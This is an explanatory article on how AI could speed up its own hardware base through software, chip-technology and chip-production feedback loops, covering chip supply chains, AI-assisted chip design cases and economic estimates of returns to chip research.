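# Hardware and industrial feedback loops in AI takeoff: chips, factories, power and robots

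## What feedback loops does AI drive beyond software?

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than every human at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, so it could design machines better than itself. Each better machine could do the same, and Good expected this to lead to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

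Researchers now call the period in which AI goes from roughly matching people to far exceeding them "AI takeoff", and they argue mostly about how long it would last. Good's story is usually told about software, with AI writing better training code that produces better AI, and so on. But AI runs on chips, which come from factories that depend on power stations, mines and construction crews. AI could in principle speed up all of these, and if software improvements ran out early, progress would depend on how fast it did so.

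*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, sets out the standard division into software, chip-technology and chip-production feedback loops. It was published by Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI.

### The three loops and their delays

In the software loop, AI takes over the research and engineering inside an AI company. It improves the training algorithms, the data and the adjustments engineers make to a model after its main training run, while the stock of chips stays the same. The resulting AI gets more out of those chips and does the next round of research. The main delay is the time it takes to train a new model, which Forethought estimates at about three months. Adjustments after training can take only days.

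In the chip-technology loop, AI does the research and design work behind better chips. Forethought's central example is AI doing all of this work at companies such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips; TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures them; and ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the finest patterns on them. The number of factories stays the same, but each new chip computes more. Developers use the new chips to train and run more capable AI, which puts more and better labor into chip research. Before developers can use the new chips, engineers have to fit the new technology into existing factories and then print enough chips to matter. Forethought estimates that this takes many months.

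The chip-production loop works by making more chips, even if the chips don't get better. AI and robots mine and transport the raw materials, then build and run the chip factories (fabs). The extra chips support more AI, which designs better robots, which build more fabs. The loop has a delay of years because fabs take that long to build.

The middle figure, "many months", fits a new chip design, which Nvidia can often send to an existing production line without waiting. It does not fit an improvement to ASML's machines, as Forethought concedes in an appendix, because someone must first build and install the improved machines. It also looks short compared with TSMC's own timeline. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said that developing a new manufacturing process such as A14, building the capacity for it and reaching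 full volume now takes five to seven years. The two figures are not directly comparable, because TSMC's starts with the research and includes new capacity, much of which Forethought would count under chip production. Still, a new process is closer to the third loop than the label "chip technology" suggests.

Improvements can arrive often despite the long delay, because TSMC develops several generations of chip process at once. Its 2-nanometer process is ramping up in 2026, A14 should reach volume production in 2028, and two variants of A14 should follow in 2029. The delay determines how soon AI's research can improve the chips that AI runs on. At TSMC's present pace, if an AI started work on a wholly new process at the end of 2026, that work would not affect volume production before the end of 2031. The AI could help sooner with processes already halfway through development.

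Wei said in TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full volume. He was answering a question about Terafab, Elon Musk's plan for a rival chip factory, and had some reason to make the business sound slow to enter. But TSMC also has customers waiting for chips it cannot yet make, which gives it a strong reason to build faster if it could.

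Forethought doubts that the slowest steps would limit overall progress for long. It argues that the steps with short delays get automated first, which yields better AI, which then finds ways to shorten the rest. That seems plausible for engineering decisions and design work, but less obvious for physical steps like pouring concrete or installing a lithography machine. Much of the disagreement about hardware in a takeoff is about how much AI can shorten these physical steps.

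### Three intelligence explosions

From the three loops Forethought builds three kinds of intelligence explosion, each defined by how much of the chain AI has to improve before progress becomes rapid:

- a software intelligence explosion, in which the software loop is enough by itself;
- an AI-technology intelligence explosion, which also needs AI-driven improvements in chip technology but no automation of physical work;
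- a full-stack intelligence explosion, which needs all three loops, including robots that build and run fabs.

Each loop adds to the earlier ones, so AI would keep improving software while it redesigned chips. A loop speeds up only if doubling the input more than doubles the output, and whether chip research meets that condition is a question about its historical record. Even if the software loop is weak, an explosion might still happen later, once AI is improving hardware too.

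Forethought expects AI to automate software research first, then chip research, then chip production. It argues that software research is entirely virtual, that AI companies can generate the training data themselves and watch their own staff do the work, and that the quick benefits give them a motive to start there. Chip research is also mostly thinking, but the data are harder to get because much of the skill passes from master to apprentice inside companies that do not build AI. The tasks are also more varied, and an AI cannot easily learn whether it did well when the test is a physical experiment. Chip production adds a huge range of manual work, and robotics has been one of the slower areas of AI to advance.

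Events so far fit the first step. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, reports in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. Binder is less convinced that physical skill will lag far behind mental skill. Binder argues that an AI that could do every remote job would already have mastered real-time control and spatial reasoning, and could therefore operate a robot. Human operators have done skilled work through remote manipulators since the late 1940s, so the machinery is good enough.

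If that is right, a shortage of robots might delay the last loop more than an inability to control them. The research group Epoch AI finds that robot production now doubles about every three years on average, and that output cannot rise far above its current trend until new robot factories open. So the loops would probably still come in the same order, though for a different reason than the one Forethought stresses.

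Even if AI mastered software and chip research on the same day, the software loop could still account for most of the early progress. Suppose a better model takes three months to train and a better chip takes a year to arrive in quantity. The software loop would then complete four cycles before the first new chips arrived.

The explosions may still have no clear boundaries between them. Forethought finds it fairly plausible that a large software explosion would shorten hardware delays before its own gains tailed off, so that progress never visibly paused. It finds a gradual course similarly plausible, in which neither software nor chip technology can sustain acceleration. Progress would then start at about its 2020–2024 pace and quicken as the factories multiply.

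### From chip design to data center

Following one AI chip through production shows where delays and shortages arise. A company such as Nvidia, Google, AMD or Amazon designs the chip and sends the design to a fab, usually one of TSMC's, since TSMC has about 90% of the world's most advanced manufacturing capacity. The fab prints many copies of the design on a silicon wafer, then cuts the wafer into pieces called logic dies, which do the calculating in the finished chip. Epoch AI estimates that the fab makes these dies roughly 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, while the *FAQ* for its component data assumes 12.

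A logic die is of little use for AI without fast memory beside it. Memory manufacturers supply this as high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips. A packaging plant then combines the logic and memory. In the most common method, CoWoS, the plant sets them side by side on a silicon interposer, a layer that contains the wires between them. It then attaches the assembly to a substrate that connects it to a circuit board, according to the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis. Packaging happens about eight weeks before shipment, so the memory has to arrive by then.

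After shipment, the chip must be installed in a server, and the server in a rack with networking and cooling equipment around it. The rack needs a building with a supply of electricity. The chip adds to the world's AI computing capacity only once all of this is in place.

Even if a new chip design went straight onto an available production line, the chips would take three or four months to get from wafer to customer. Forethought assumes that training an entire new model takes just as long.

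A shortage at any one of these stages holds up every later stage, and the stage in shortest supply changes over time. Epoch AI estimates that the four big designers used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic production. Packaging and memory were therefore the main limits that year. Phones and other products took most of the logic wafers, so AI companies could expand by outbidding other buyers instead of waiting for new fabs, but three doublings of AI's wafer use from 12% would take up nearly all of that logic production.

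By 2026 logic chips were scarce as well. Wei said in April that supply would stay very tight and that TSMC was trying to build three more fabs for its 3-nanometer process. Packaging also remained tight, and in July Wei said the shortage was limiting customers' growth. He welcomed a rival packaging technology for that reason.

The final stage worries chipmakers too. TSMC checks the progress of its customers' data centers, down to the buildings and the racks, to make sure its chips will not end up in storage. So far construction at the largest sites has roughly kept up. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that the record power capacity for a single data center doubles every 10 months, though the record is weak evidence about the average site.

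### Doubling time, effective compute and backlog

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a page of running statistics. At that rate, quarterly sales double about every nine months (ln 2 / ln 2.5 ≈ 0.76 years) and would grow about 16-fold in three years. Growth was faster in 2023, when Epoch AI puts it at roughly sixfold a year, a doubling time of under five months.

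These figures are for new chips. The total number of chips in use can grow at a different rate, and Epoch AI estimates that it tripled in 2025. Forecasts of hardware growth are easy to misread when they do not specify whether they are for new chips or for all chips in use.

Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. OpenAI tripled the power capacity of its data centers in both 2024 and 2025, and because newer chips do more with each watt, its computing power grew about fourfold a year. If better algorithms also let the company get the same result with a third of the computing power after a year, its effective compute would grow by about four times three, or twelvefold, in that year. Each of the three feedback loops increases a different part of this product. Chip production adds chips, chip technology makes each chip more powerful, and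 better software lets developers do more with the same computing power. One company can also grow by taking a larger share of the world's chips, as OpenAI did in 2025, but that doesn't increase the world's total.

Lead time is build time plus backlog, the wait behind earlier orders. For gas turbines, which many data center developers want for electricity, much of the lead time can be backlog. In July 2026, the manufacturer GE Vernova had 53 gigawatts of turbine equipment on order and another 63 gigawatts of reserved production slots, and it expected output to reach an annual rate of 20 gigawatts that quarter (Turbomachinery Magazine, 2026). At that rate, the 116 gigawatts would take almost six years to produce. The company plans to raise annual output to 24 gigawatts in 2028 and 30 in 2030. If output rises steadily between those targets, the queue would clear around the start of 2031. Consistent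 with this estimate, Martucci (2026) reports in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* that the company is already taking reservations for 2031 deliveries.

The wait for a turbine is mostly time in a queue, so more turbine factories would shorten it even if each turbine took just as long to make. The two to three years that Wei gives for constructing a fab would shrink only if the construction itself went faster. AI and robots might help with both problems, but by different means, and evidence that they can shorten one delay is not evidence that they can shorten the other.

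### The industrial explosion

The chip loops raise computing power, while in an industrial explosion all physical production grows very fast because machines can build and run the factories that make more machines. As Binder explains it, there is little point in building many more factories today because nobody would be free to staff them. People therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Once robots can do the work, factories can produce their own workers, and a much larger share of output can go into further growth.

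Binder measures this growth in physical output, such as tons of steel and kilowatt-hours of electricity, because prices would shift too much for GDP to be very informative. Binder also assumes no new technology and no AI that improves itself. The sharpest contrast with Good's intelligence explosion is that production would compound even if the AI never became more capable, since twice as many robots and factories can build about twice as many more.

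The extra production feeds back into AI mainly through energy and chips. An economy with more power stations, machine tools and construction robots can build and power more fabs and data centers. The additional chips can run more AI, which can operate the robots and do research. Chips would be a small part of such an economy's output. Binder finds that the robots and chips needed to automate production make up only a small fraction of total output.

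In practice, the industrial explosion overlaps with the chip-production loop. Forethought's version of that loop includes mining and transport, and a large enough expansion of chipmaking would need new power stations and new factories to build chipmaking tools. Past a certain size, robots could not keep increasing chip production without also expanding most of heavy industry.

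## How much is AI already speeding up chip design?

AI now does some of the work at every stage of chip design, and it probably got at least one major chip to the factory months sooner. It has sped up chip improvement much less, because design takes up only part of the time needed to bring out a new chip.

Engineers first choose the chip's architecture, which covers what calculating units and memory it will have and how data will move between them. They then describe the logic in code, using a language such as Verilog. In verification, they check that the logic does what it should. In physical layout, they decide where every component and wire goes. Finally, they send the finished layout to the fab, a step called tape-out.

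### Architecture and logic code

AI agents can already take a small chip from a written description to a final layout. In *Design Conductor* (2026), Krishna, Krishna and Chin gave an agent a 219-word description of a simple processor. Working alone for 12 hours, the agent produced several versions designed to run at 1.48 gigahertz. The processor would be about as fast as a cheap Intel chip from 2011. The agent laid it out for an academic model of a 7-nanometer process, not a real one. The team found that the agent was weak at reasoning about architecture and needed very precise instructions. Two months later, the same team reported in *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026) that a new version of the agent had taken 80 hours to design a chip for running AI models.

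The startup Architect Labs has given AI more freedom over the architecture. Its *Introducing Frostbite* (2026) describes a general-purpose processor for which AI developed everything from the instruction set to the layout. The company reports 4.59 times the performance per watt of a modern processor core on 25 test programs. TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026) points out that people chose those programs and that the agents could tune their designs on ten of them. Architect Labs has taken Frostbite only as far as the final layout file, so the figure is an estimate for a chip that has not been manufactured. If real chips came close to it, that would be the best evidence so far that AI can invent better architectures.

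At the large companies, AI mostly improves pieces of a design that engineers have already planned. In Google's AlphaEvolve, language models propose programs, automatic tests score them, and the models build on the best ones. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system rewrote the Verilog code for a heavily optimized arithmetic circuit to remove unnecessary bits. Google added the change to an upcoming TPU, its in-house AI chip. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) called the system a regular tool for designing the next TPUs. The system also took two days to find better rules for deciding which data to keep in a cache, a small fast memory. Similar work had previously taken people months. Google DeepMind doesn't report in either post how much power or space the new circuit saves.

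Help from AI reduced the area of two kinds of calculating unit in OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, by 8% and 10%, according to OpenAI figures reported in *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026). Smaller units leave room for more of them, so AI can improve a chip as well as speed up its design.

### Verification

Engineers test a chip design heavily before tape-out, when they release it for manufacturing, because a fault found later can force them to make new masks (the stencils for printing the chip) and start printing again. For Redwood, an earlier chip from Architect Labs, two people wrote the specification, and AI wrote and verified all the logic code in under two weeks. The tests covered more than 95% of the code and functions, according to *一颗完全由AI设计的芯片，全球首款！* on the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn). Redwood now runs real AI models on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can rewire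 to imitate other chips. The company's claim that Redwood has 1.75 times the throughput of a small Nvidia computer is a projection for a Samsung process, not a measurement.

Architect Labs says its system can rebuild and recheck a changed design within 48 hours, except for tests of the entire chip, which take as long as conventional design software takes to run. The agents sold by Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens, the main suppliers of that software, also depend on older tools (Downing, 2026, *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026*), so faster reasoning by the agents would not shorten the simulations.

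### Layout and the AlphaChip dispute

Layout is the part of chip design where Google has used AI longest, and where researchers have argued most about whether it works. A chip contains some large blocks, mostly memories, and many small cells. The positions of the large blocks strongly affect the length of the wires. In 2021 Google researchers published a method in *Nature* for placing these blocks by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves through trial and error. The program placed the blocks one at a time, then received a score based on estimates of wire length and crowding. Google claimed that the program could match or beat human experts in under six hours.

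Outsiders had trouble checking Google's claims. The code Google released in January 2022 was not enough to reproduce the results, and it came without a dataset, according to *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, by Cheng, Kahng and colleagues. This group, at the University of California, San Diego, tried to supply what was missing. In March 2023 Andrew Kahng presented its finding that the method did not perform as Google claimed, Communications of the ACM reported. Kahng had reviewed the Google paper for *Nature* and written an accompanying commentary. The journal retracted the commentary after his view changed, according to Retraction Watch's *Nature flags doubts over Google AI study, pulls commentary* (2023).

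In *The False Dawn*, Markov (2023) concluded from two outside evaluations that Google's method was slower than commercial software and gave worse results. The method also performed worse than human designers and simulated annealing, a decades-old technique that makes random changes and gradually stops accepting those that make the result worse.

Google's team replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that the San Diego group had not run the method properly. It said the group had skipped pre-training, in which the program trains on blocks from earlier chips, had used much less computing power, and had stopped training too soon. The objection is serious because learning from earlier chips is supposed to be the method's main advantage over ordinary search. But Google's evidence for the full method comes largely from its own unpublished designs. Google reports that it used the method in three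 more generations of TPU, each time for a larger share of the blocks and with a wider lead over human experts. Patrick Madden, a computer scientist and critic of the work, told Communications of the ACM that Google could simply run the public benchmarks itself.

Google has kept using the method for many generations of chips, so it is probably useful. That doesn't show that it beats the best commercial software, because Google emphasizes the comparison with human experts. *Nature* did not retract the paper, and published an addendum in 2024. At the same time, Google named the method AlphaChip and released a pre-trained version (Google DeepMind, *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*).

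Two of AlphaChip's creators, Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, have since founded Ricursive Intelligence, which aims to automate chip design more broadly. In November 2026 the company released a variant of the language model behind its design platform. The headline result in its announcement, *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model*, is a high coding score, which is only indirect evidence of skill at designing chips.

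### Masks and manufacturing research

After tape-out, light shining on a mask prints the chip's pattern on the wafer. The light blurs patterns this fine, so engineers compute a distorted mask that will print the shape they want. This work, called computational lithography, takes a lot of computing power. Google DeepMind reports that Substrate, a company working on chip manufacturing, used AlphaEvolve to make its lithography software several times faster and can now run much larger simulations. The faster software does not speed up the printing itself.

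Fabs also use machine learning to trace defects to the machine or step that caused them, though chipmakers publish little about how much time this saves. Engineers still have to test a suspected cause on real wafers, which take weeks to pass through a fab.

### Measured gains and company projections

Jalapeño, which OpenAI built with the chip designer Broadcom to run AI models, is the best-documented case of AI speeding up the design of a major chip. OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) credits AI with helping engineers explore and check designs faster, so that the chip went from initial design to tape-out in nine months. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months from the hiring of the first team members. They still consider this extremely fast and take it as evidence that AI speeds up chip design, but they also credit heavy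 spending, pragmatic choices and a very strong team. OpenAI doesn't estimate how long the work would have taken without AI, so the time AI saved could be one month or many.

The chip taped out in November 2025, so its designers had only the AI available by then. Today's models could presumably do more, but chips designed with their help will take another year or two to arrive in large numbers.

The gains that companies have measured most clearly are in software for existing chips, so they belong to the software loop. OpenAI found that AI-written code for selected parts of one model ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast on Jalapeño as code by human experts. At Google, AlphaEvolve found a better way to assign jobs to machines, which recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. It also sped up an important operation in Gemini, Google's main AI model, by 23%, which cut the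 model's training time by 1%.

The companies that sell design tools promise far more. Siemens says AI can cut design time up to tenfold, according to Design & Reuse's *Siemens EDA Says AI Can Cut Chip Design Time*, and the startup Cognichip talks of going from months to days. Cadence claims its new Maestro models give up to 30% better results than a general-purpose model, but only selected customers can get early access this quarter, as Downing (2026) reports in *Cadence reveals Maestro, fine-tuned AI models*. Synopsys plans to make Autopilot, a set of seven design agents, generally available by the end of 2026, and is building a model with OpenAI to operate its design tools. Nvidia is also using agents in its own chip design, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia is putting its Vera CPUs to work alongside AI agents* (2026). The tenfold figure is a best case, and most of these products are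 too new to have a record on finished chips.

### Why faster design gives a limited speedup

Even if the vendors are right about tenfold speedups in design tasks, chips would not improve ten times as fast. AlphaEvolve sped up one operation in Gemini's training by 23%, but this cut total training time by only 1% because the operation made up roughly 5% of it. Similarly, speeding up one design task shortens the development of a new chip generation only in proportion to that task's share of the total time.

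Suppose a generation takes 36 months from the start of design to volume production, and design takes nine of them. If AI makes design four times faster, it takes 2.25 months, and the generation shrinks to 29.25 months. The gain is 36 / 29.25, or about 1.23 times. In general, if design is a fraction *p* of the total and AI makes it *s* times faster, the overall speedup is:

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

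With *p* at one quarter, the tenfold speedup that Siemens describes gives 1.29 times. Design that took no time at all would give 1.33.

Jalapeño's schedule is close to this example. Its nine months of design began around February 2025, and Shan and colleagues expect most of its production near the end of 2027, about 34 months after design began. If design would have taken twice as long without AI, then AI shortened the total from 43 months to 34, a speedup of 1.26 times.

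The example assumes that each generation starts when the last one ends, but companies usually work on several at once. Faster design might then let a company release more kinds of chip, or finalize each design later, when it knows more about the AI models the chip will run. The formula leaves out these benefits, though faster design doesn't shorten the months after tape-out.

To double the pace in the example, AI would have to shorten the generation to 18 months. Even if design were four times faster, the other 27 months would have to shrink to less than 16. Jalapeño's engineers spent only three of the first nine months after tape-out testing actual chips, and by August 2026 a revised version was already in the fab. AI can help find faults in the first chips and write software for them, but someone still has to make the masks, process the wafers, test the revised chips and build up production.

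Bigger gains would also require AI to speed up research into manufacturing processes. This research takes TSMC much longer than its customers take to design a chip. Much of it depends on physical experiments, so AI would have to learn more from each experiment, or robots would have to run more of them.

### Is it a loop yet?

Google is the closest to having such a feedback loop. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, which run on TPUs, and it has changed a circuit in the next generation of TPUs. But the gains Google has measured are tiny compared with existing hardware growth. Sales of AI computing power are growing 2.5-fold a year, so a 0.7% gain equals about three days of growth. The new circuit may save more, but there is no public evidence that it noticeably speeds up the next round of research.

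OpenAI expects to have only a limited number of Jalapeño systems running this year, and it did not design the chip for training new models, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026). The second generation is already well into development, so the first Jalapeño chips will arrive too late to help much with designing it.

AI helps engineers design better chips, but those chips have not yet noticeably sped up the AI that will design their successors. Stronger AI will keep raising engineers' productivity, but whether the gains could ever sustain themselves depends on how quickly chip improvements get harder to find. Design takes a quarter of the schedule, so most of the delay in each cycle of better AI and better chips is in the fab.

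## Do returns to chip research stay high enough for progress to accelerate?

Each improvement in chips tends to be harder to find than the last, so the chip-technology loop speeds up only if the AI workforce doing the research grows faster than the difficulty. From 1971 to 2014, transistor density doubled about five times for every doubling of research effort. AIs doing the research probably couldn't match that ratio, because they would add thinking without adding labs and test wafers. But the loop speeds up as long as the ratio is above one, and they would probably achieve that.

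### The research equation

Economists often describe research with an equation like this:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-b} R^{c}$$

Here *A* is chip performance per dollar, *t* is time, *dA/dt* is the rate at which performance per dollar improves, and *R* is research effort per year. The exponent *b* measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If *b* were zero, a fixed research effort would raise performance by the same percentage every year. With *b* above zero, that percentage shrinks as chips get better. The exponent *c* measures how much extra research effort helps. If *c* is 1, doubling the effort doubles the rate of progress. If *c* is below 1, some of the extra effort is wasted, for example because two teams make the same discovery.

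Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of performance:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \frac{R^{c}}{A^{b}}$$

Now suppose that AI does all the research and that the budget for running it stays the same. Chips that are twice as good per dollar can then run twice as many AI researchers, so *R* = *kA* for some constant *k*. The growth rate becomes:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = k^{c} A^{c-b}$$

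As chips improve, growth speeds up if *c* is larger than *b*, stays steady if the two are equal, and slows down if *c* is smaller. The returns parameter *r* is *c* divided by *b*, so progress accelerates when *r* is above 1. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the same ratio, which economists usually write as λ/β.

Researchers can estimate *r* without knowing *b* and *c* separately. If performance has grown at a steady rate, *R* to the power *c* must have grown as fast as *A* to the power *b*, so *r* equals the growth rate of performance divided by the growth rate of research effort. When effort has grown steadily for a long time, cumulative research grows at the same rate as annual research, so *r* is also the number of times performance doubles each time cumulative research doubles.

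### Fifty years of chip research

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) produced the best-known estimate for chips in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They collected data on research spending by 30 semiconductor companies and 11 makers of chipmaking equipment. For conglomerates such as IBM and Samsung, they used patents to estimate how much of the research was about semiconductors. They then divided the spending by the average pay of highly skilled workers to get the number of researchers it could have hired.

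By this measure, research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or about 6.8% a year. Over the same period, the number of transistors on a chip doubled roughly every two years, a continuous growth rate of 35% a year. Dividing 35 by 6.8 gives an *r* of about 5. The 2020 version of Bloom and colleagues' paper has the same main finding, that doubling chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

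The estimate of *r* depends on whose research counts. Depending on how broadly chip research is defined, effort rose between 8-fold, which gives an *r* of 7.3, and 26-fold, which gives 4.6. Intel's research effort alone rose 347-fold, which gives an *r* of 2.6. But Intel accounted for 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so most of that rise reflects one company's growth from a very small base.

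Bloom and colleagues present chips as a leading example of ideas getting harder to find, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also cites computer hardware as a field with diminishing returns. Falling research productivity is nevertheless compatible with a high *r* for the chip-technology loop. Economists define research productivity here as the percentage growth in chip density per researcher. It fell 18-fold over the 43 years to 2014 because the industry needed 18 times as many researchers to keep density growing at 35% a year. In the same period, density doubled more than 21 times, an increase of about three million-fold. If the researchers had been programs whose numbers grew in line with density, their numbers would also have grown about three million-fold, far more than the 18-fold increase needed to keep progress steady.

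Chips have the mildest diminishing returns of any case Bloom and colleagues estimate, except for one measure of cotton yields that shows none. They put *b* at 0.2 for chips (taking *c* as 1) and above 3 for the US economy as a whole, which would make the economy's *r* about 0.3. Research productivity fell quickly in chips mainly because the industry expanded its research so quickly.

### How quickly would progress accelerate?

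Take the simple case in which *c* is 1. Each doubling of performance then requires 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before. With *r* at 5, that is only 15% more. Meanwhile the better chips have doubled the number of AI researchers. The next doubling therefore takes 1.15 / 2, or 0.57 times as long. In general, each doubling takes this many times as long as the last:

$$2^{1/r - 1}$$

This is 0.57 for an *r* of 5, 0.71 for an *r* of 2, exactly 1 for an *r* of 1, and 2 for an *r* of 0.5. The table below shows how many months the first five doublings take if the first takes two years. The last column adds a fixed delay of 12 months to each doubling to allow for fitting the new technology into fabs and making enough chips.

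| Doubling | *r* = 5 | *r* = 2 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 5, with delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 36 |
| Second | 13.8 | 17.0 | 24 | 48 | 25.8 |
| Third | 7.9 | 12.0 | 24 | 96 | 19.9 |
| Fourth | 4.5 | 8.5 | 24 | 192 | 16.5 |
| Fifth | 2.6 | 6.0 | 24 | 384 | 14.6 |

With an *r* of 5 and no delay, doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into less than five years. That can't happen, partly because *r* would fall as chips approached physical limits and partly because of the delay. In the last column, research time soon becomes negligible, but the delay keeps every doubling to at least 12 months. A higher *r* would only make doubling times approach that minimum sooner.

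The floor depends on the overly strict assumption that each doubling must wait for the one before. TSMC takes five to seven years to develop a new process, but chips have improved much faster than that would suggest because work on successive generations overlaps. A large enough AI workforce might also achieve a fourfold or eightfold improvement in a single generation. Still, until the new chips arrive, the AI researchers have to rely on the old ones or on better software.

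### Labs, wafers and outside help

Bloom and colleagues counted spending on equipment and materials as well as researchers. Their *r* of 5 is therefore the return to doubling all three, whereas AI would at first increase only the mental work.

Suppose mental work accounts for a share *s* of research input, and doubling that work, with the same labs and the same number of experiments, multiplies effective research by 2^*s*. The returns parameter for AI researchers is then *s* times *r*. If *r* is 5 and *s* is one half, the parameter is 2.5. With *r* still at 5, the parameter drops below 1 only if *s* is less than one fifth.

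That leaves a lot of room, but the calculation assumes that better thinking can always partly make up for a lack of experiments. This may not be true of manufacturing research, which depends on slow tests with real wafers. If AI already chooses every experiment as well as anyone could, a million more AI researchers would achieve nothing until somebody builds more test lines. Robots and extra fabs could provide them, but chip production would then limit how fast chip technology improves. Design work at a company like Nvidia depends less on experiments, so *s* is probably higher there than at TSMC or ASML.

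Chipmakers also benefited from research they didn't pay for, such as advances in materials science. Bloom and colleagues point out that this doesn't weaken their finding that research productivity fell, since outside help would make productivity look higher. It is more of a problem for the feedback loop. If some of the progress came from other fields, the return to the industry's own research was less than 5, and those fields might not speed up if AI worked only on chips.

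Better chips have also long made better chip-design tools possible. Those tools contributed to the growth in density, so the historical *r* already includes their benefit. Adding a bonus for improved design tools to an *r* of 5 would count that benefit twice.

### Duplicated effort

Researchers working in parallel get in each other's way, but this doesn't in itself make the estimate of *r* too high. When Bloom and colleagues recalculated their results with *c* at 0.75 as a check, the estimated decline in research productivity fell from 6.8% to 5.1% a year. That lowers *b* from about 0.2 to 0.15, so the ratio of *c* to *b* is still 5.

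Duplication does weaken the acceleration. When *c* is below 1, each doubling takes 2^(*c*(1/*r* − 1)) times as long as the last. With *r* at 5, that ratio is 0.76 when *c* is 0.5, compared with 0.57 when *c* is 1.

The historical value of *c* may also be a poor guide to a sudden expansion in research. Bloom and colleagues expect more duplication if the industry tried to double its research within a year than if it grew gradually. The data come from decades in which research effort grew by about 7% a year, whereas AI could multiply it many times over in a year or two. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists measuring the return to research outside steady growth as future work, along with extending its model to hardware.

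### Slower progress after 2008

AI companies care more about computing power per dollar than about transistor density. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, built an early model of takeoff that included both hardware and software research. The full version, *Takeoff speeds report*, compares the growth of cumulative chip research with the growth of computing power per dollar:

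| Period | *r* | Growth in computing power per dollar per year | Growth in cumulative research per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–2008 | 7.1 | 61% | 8.5% |
| 2008–2018 | 4.3 | 23% | 5.4% |
| Graphics chips only, 2006–2022 | 5.2 | 28% | 5.4% |

Growth in computing power per dollar slowed sharply after 2008, and slower growth in research explains only part of the slowdown. If *r* had stayed at 7.1, research growth of 5.4% would still have raised computing power per dollar by 38% a year. It rose by 23%, so returns had fallen too, as one would expect if shrinking transistors was getting harder. Even these values of *r* may be too high, because some of the earlier fall in cost came from experience in making chips, not from research.

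Davidson used an *r* of 5.2, the figure for graphics chips, and had it fall towards zero as chips approached physical limits. Even so, hardware responded slowly in the model. Davidson assumed that growing interest in AI would raise annual growth in research spending from about 4% to 17%. Computing power per dollar would eventually double every nine months, but reaching that rate would take more than ten years, because each year's research is small compared with the preceding decades of research. A one-time jump in research, such as a large AI workforce would provide, would shorten the wait, so Davidson worried that this estimate was too cautious.

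In the model's median result, AI took about three years to go from being able to automate 20% of mental work to being able to automate all of it. This result depends on software and spending as well as chips, and it leaves out the delay between developing AI and using it.

More recent data show no further slowdown for AI chips. According to Epoch AI's *chip performance per dollar*, the performance a dollar bought rose about 49% a year between 2023 and 2025, doubling every 1.7 years. Davidson's figure for graphics chips is equivalent to about 32% a year. Epoch AI doesn't estimate how much research went into the recent gains, but *r* would be below 1 only if research effort had grown more than 49% a year. According to Davidson, Nvidia's research spending grew 19% a year from 2016 to 2021.

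But three years is a short period, and most of the gain came from one generation of chips. Performance per dollar was almost flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Prices also reflect profit margins. Google's TPU v6e has about 2.5 times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300, partly because Epoch AI prices it at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, which doesn't include a markup like Nvidia's. If competition cut Nvidia's margin, performance per dollar would jump without any new research.

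### New chips and the installed stock

The equation assumes that AI researchers run on the latest chips, but in practice they run on whatever chips companies own. In *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's economic model of AI automation, better software raises the effective compute of every chip in use, while better hardware helps only through newly bought chips.

If a company replaces a fifth of its chips each year and new chips suddenly become twice as good, its total computing power rises by only 20% in the first year and takes five years to double. If AI research speeds up in proportion to total computing power, the chip-technology loop would respond just as slowly.

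Improvements in chips currently reach the AI doing the research quickly because the stock of chips is growing so fast. The number of AI chips in use tripled in 2025, so about two-thirds of those in use at the end of the year were new. Purchases could level off if fabs or power supplies couldn't keep up. The stock would then grow more slowly, and each improvement would also take longer to reach the AI.

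### The odds of acceleration

Forethought starts from a historical *r* of about 5 and lowers it because AI would add only mental work and because chips are nearing physical limits. It still thinks that doubling mental work would probably more than double chip performance. Ignoring obstacles such as regulation and war, it estimates about a 65% chance that the chip-technology loop would accelerate by itself.

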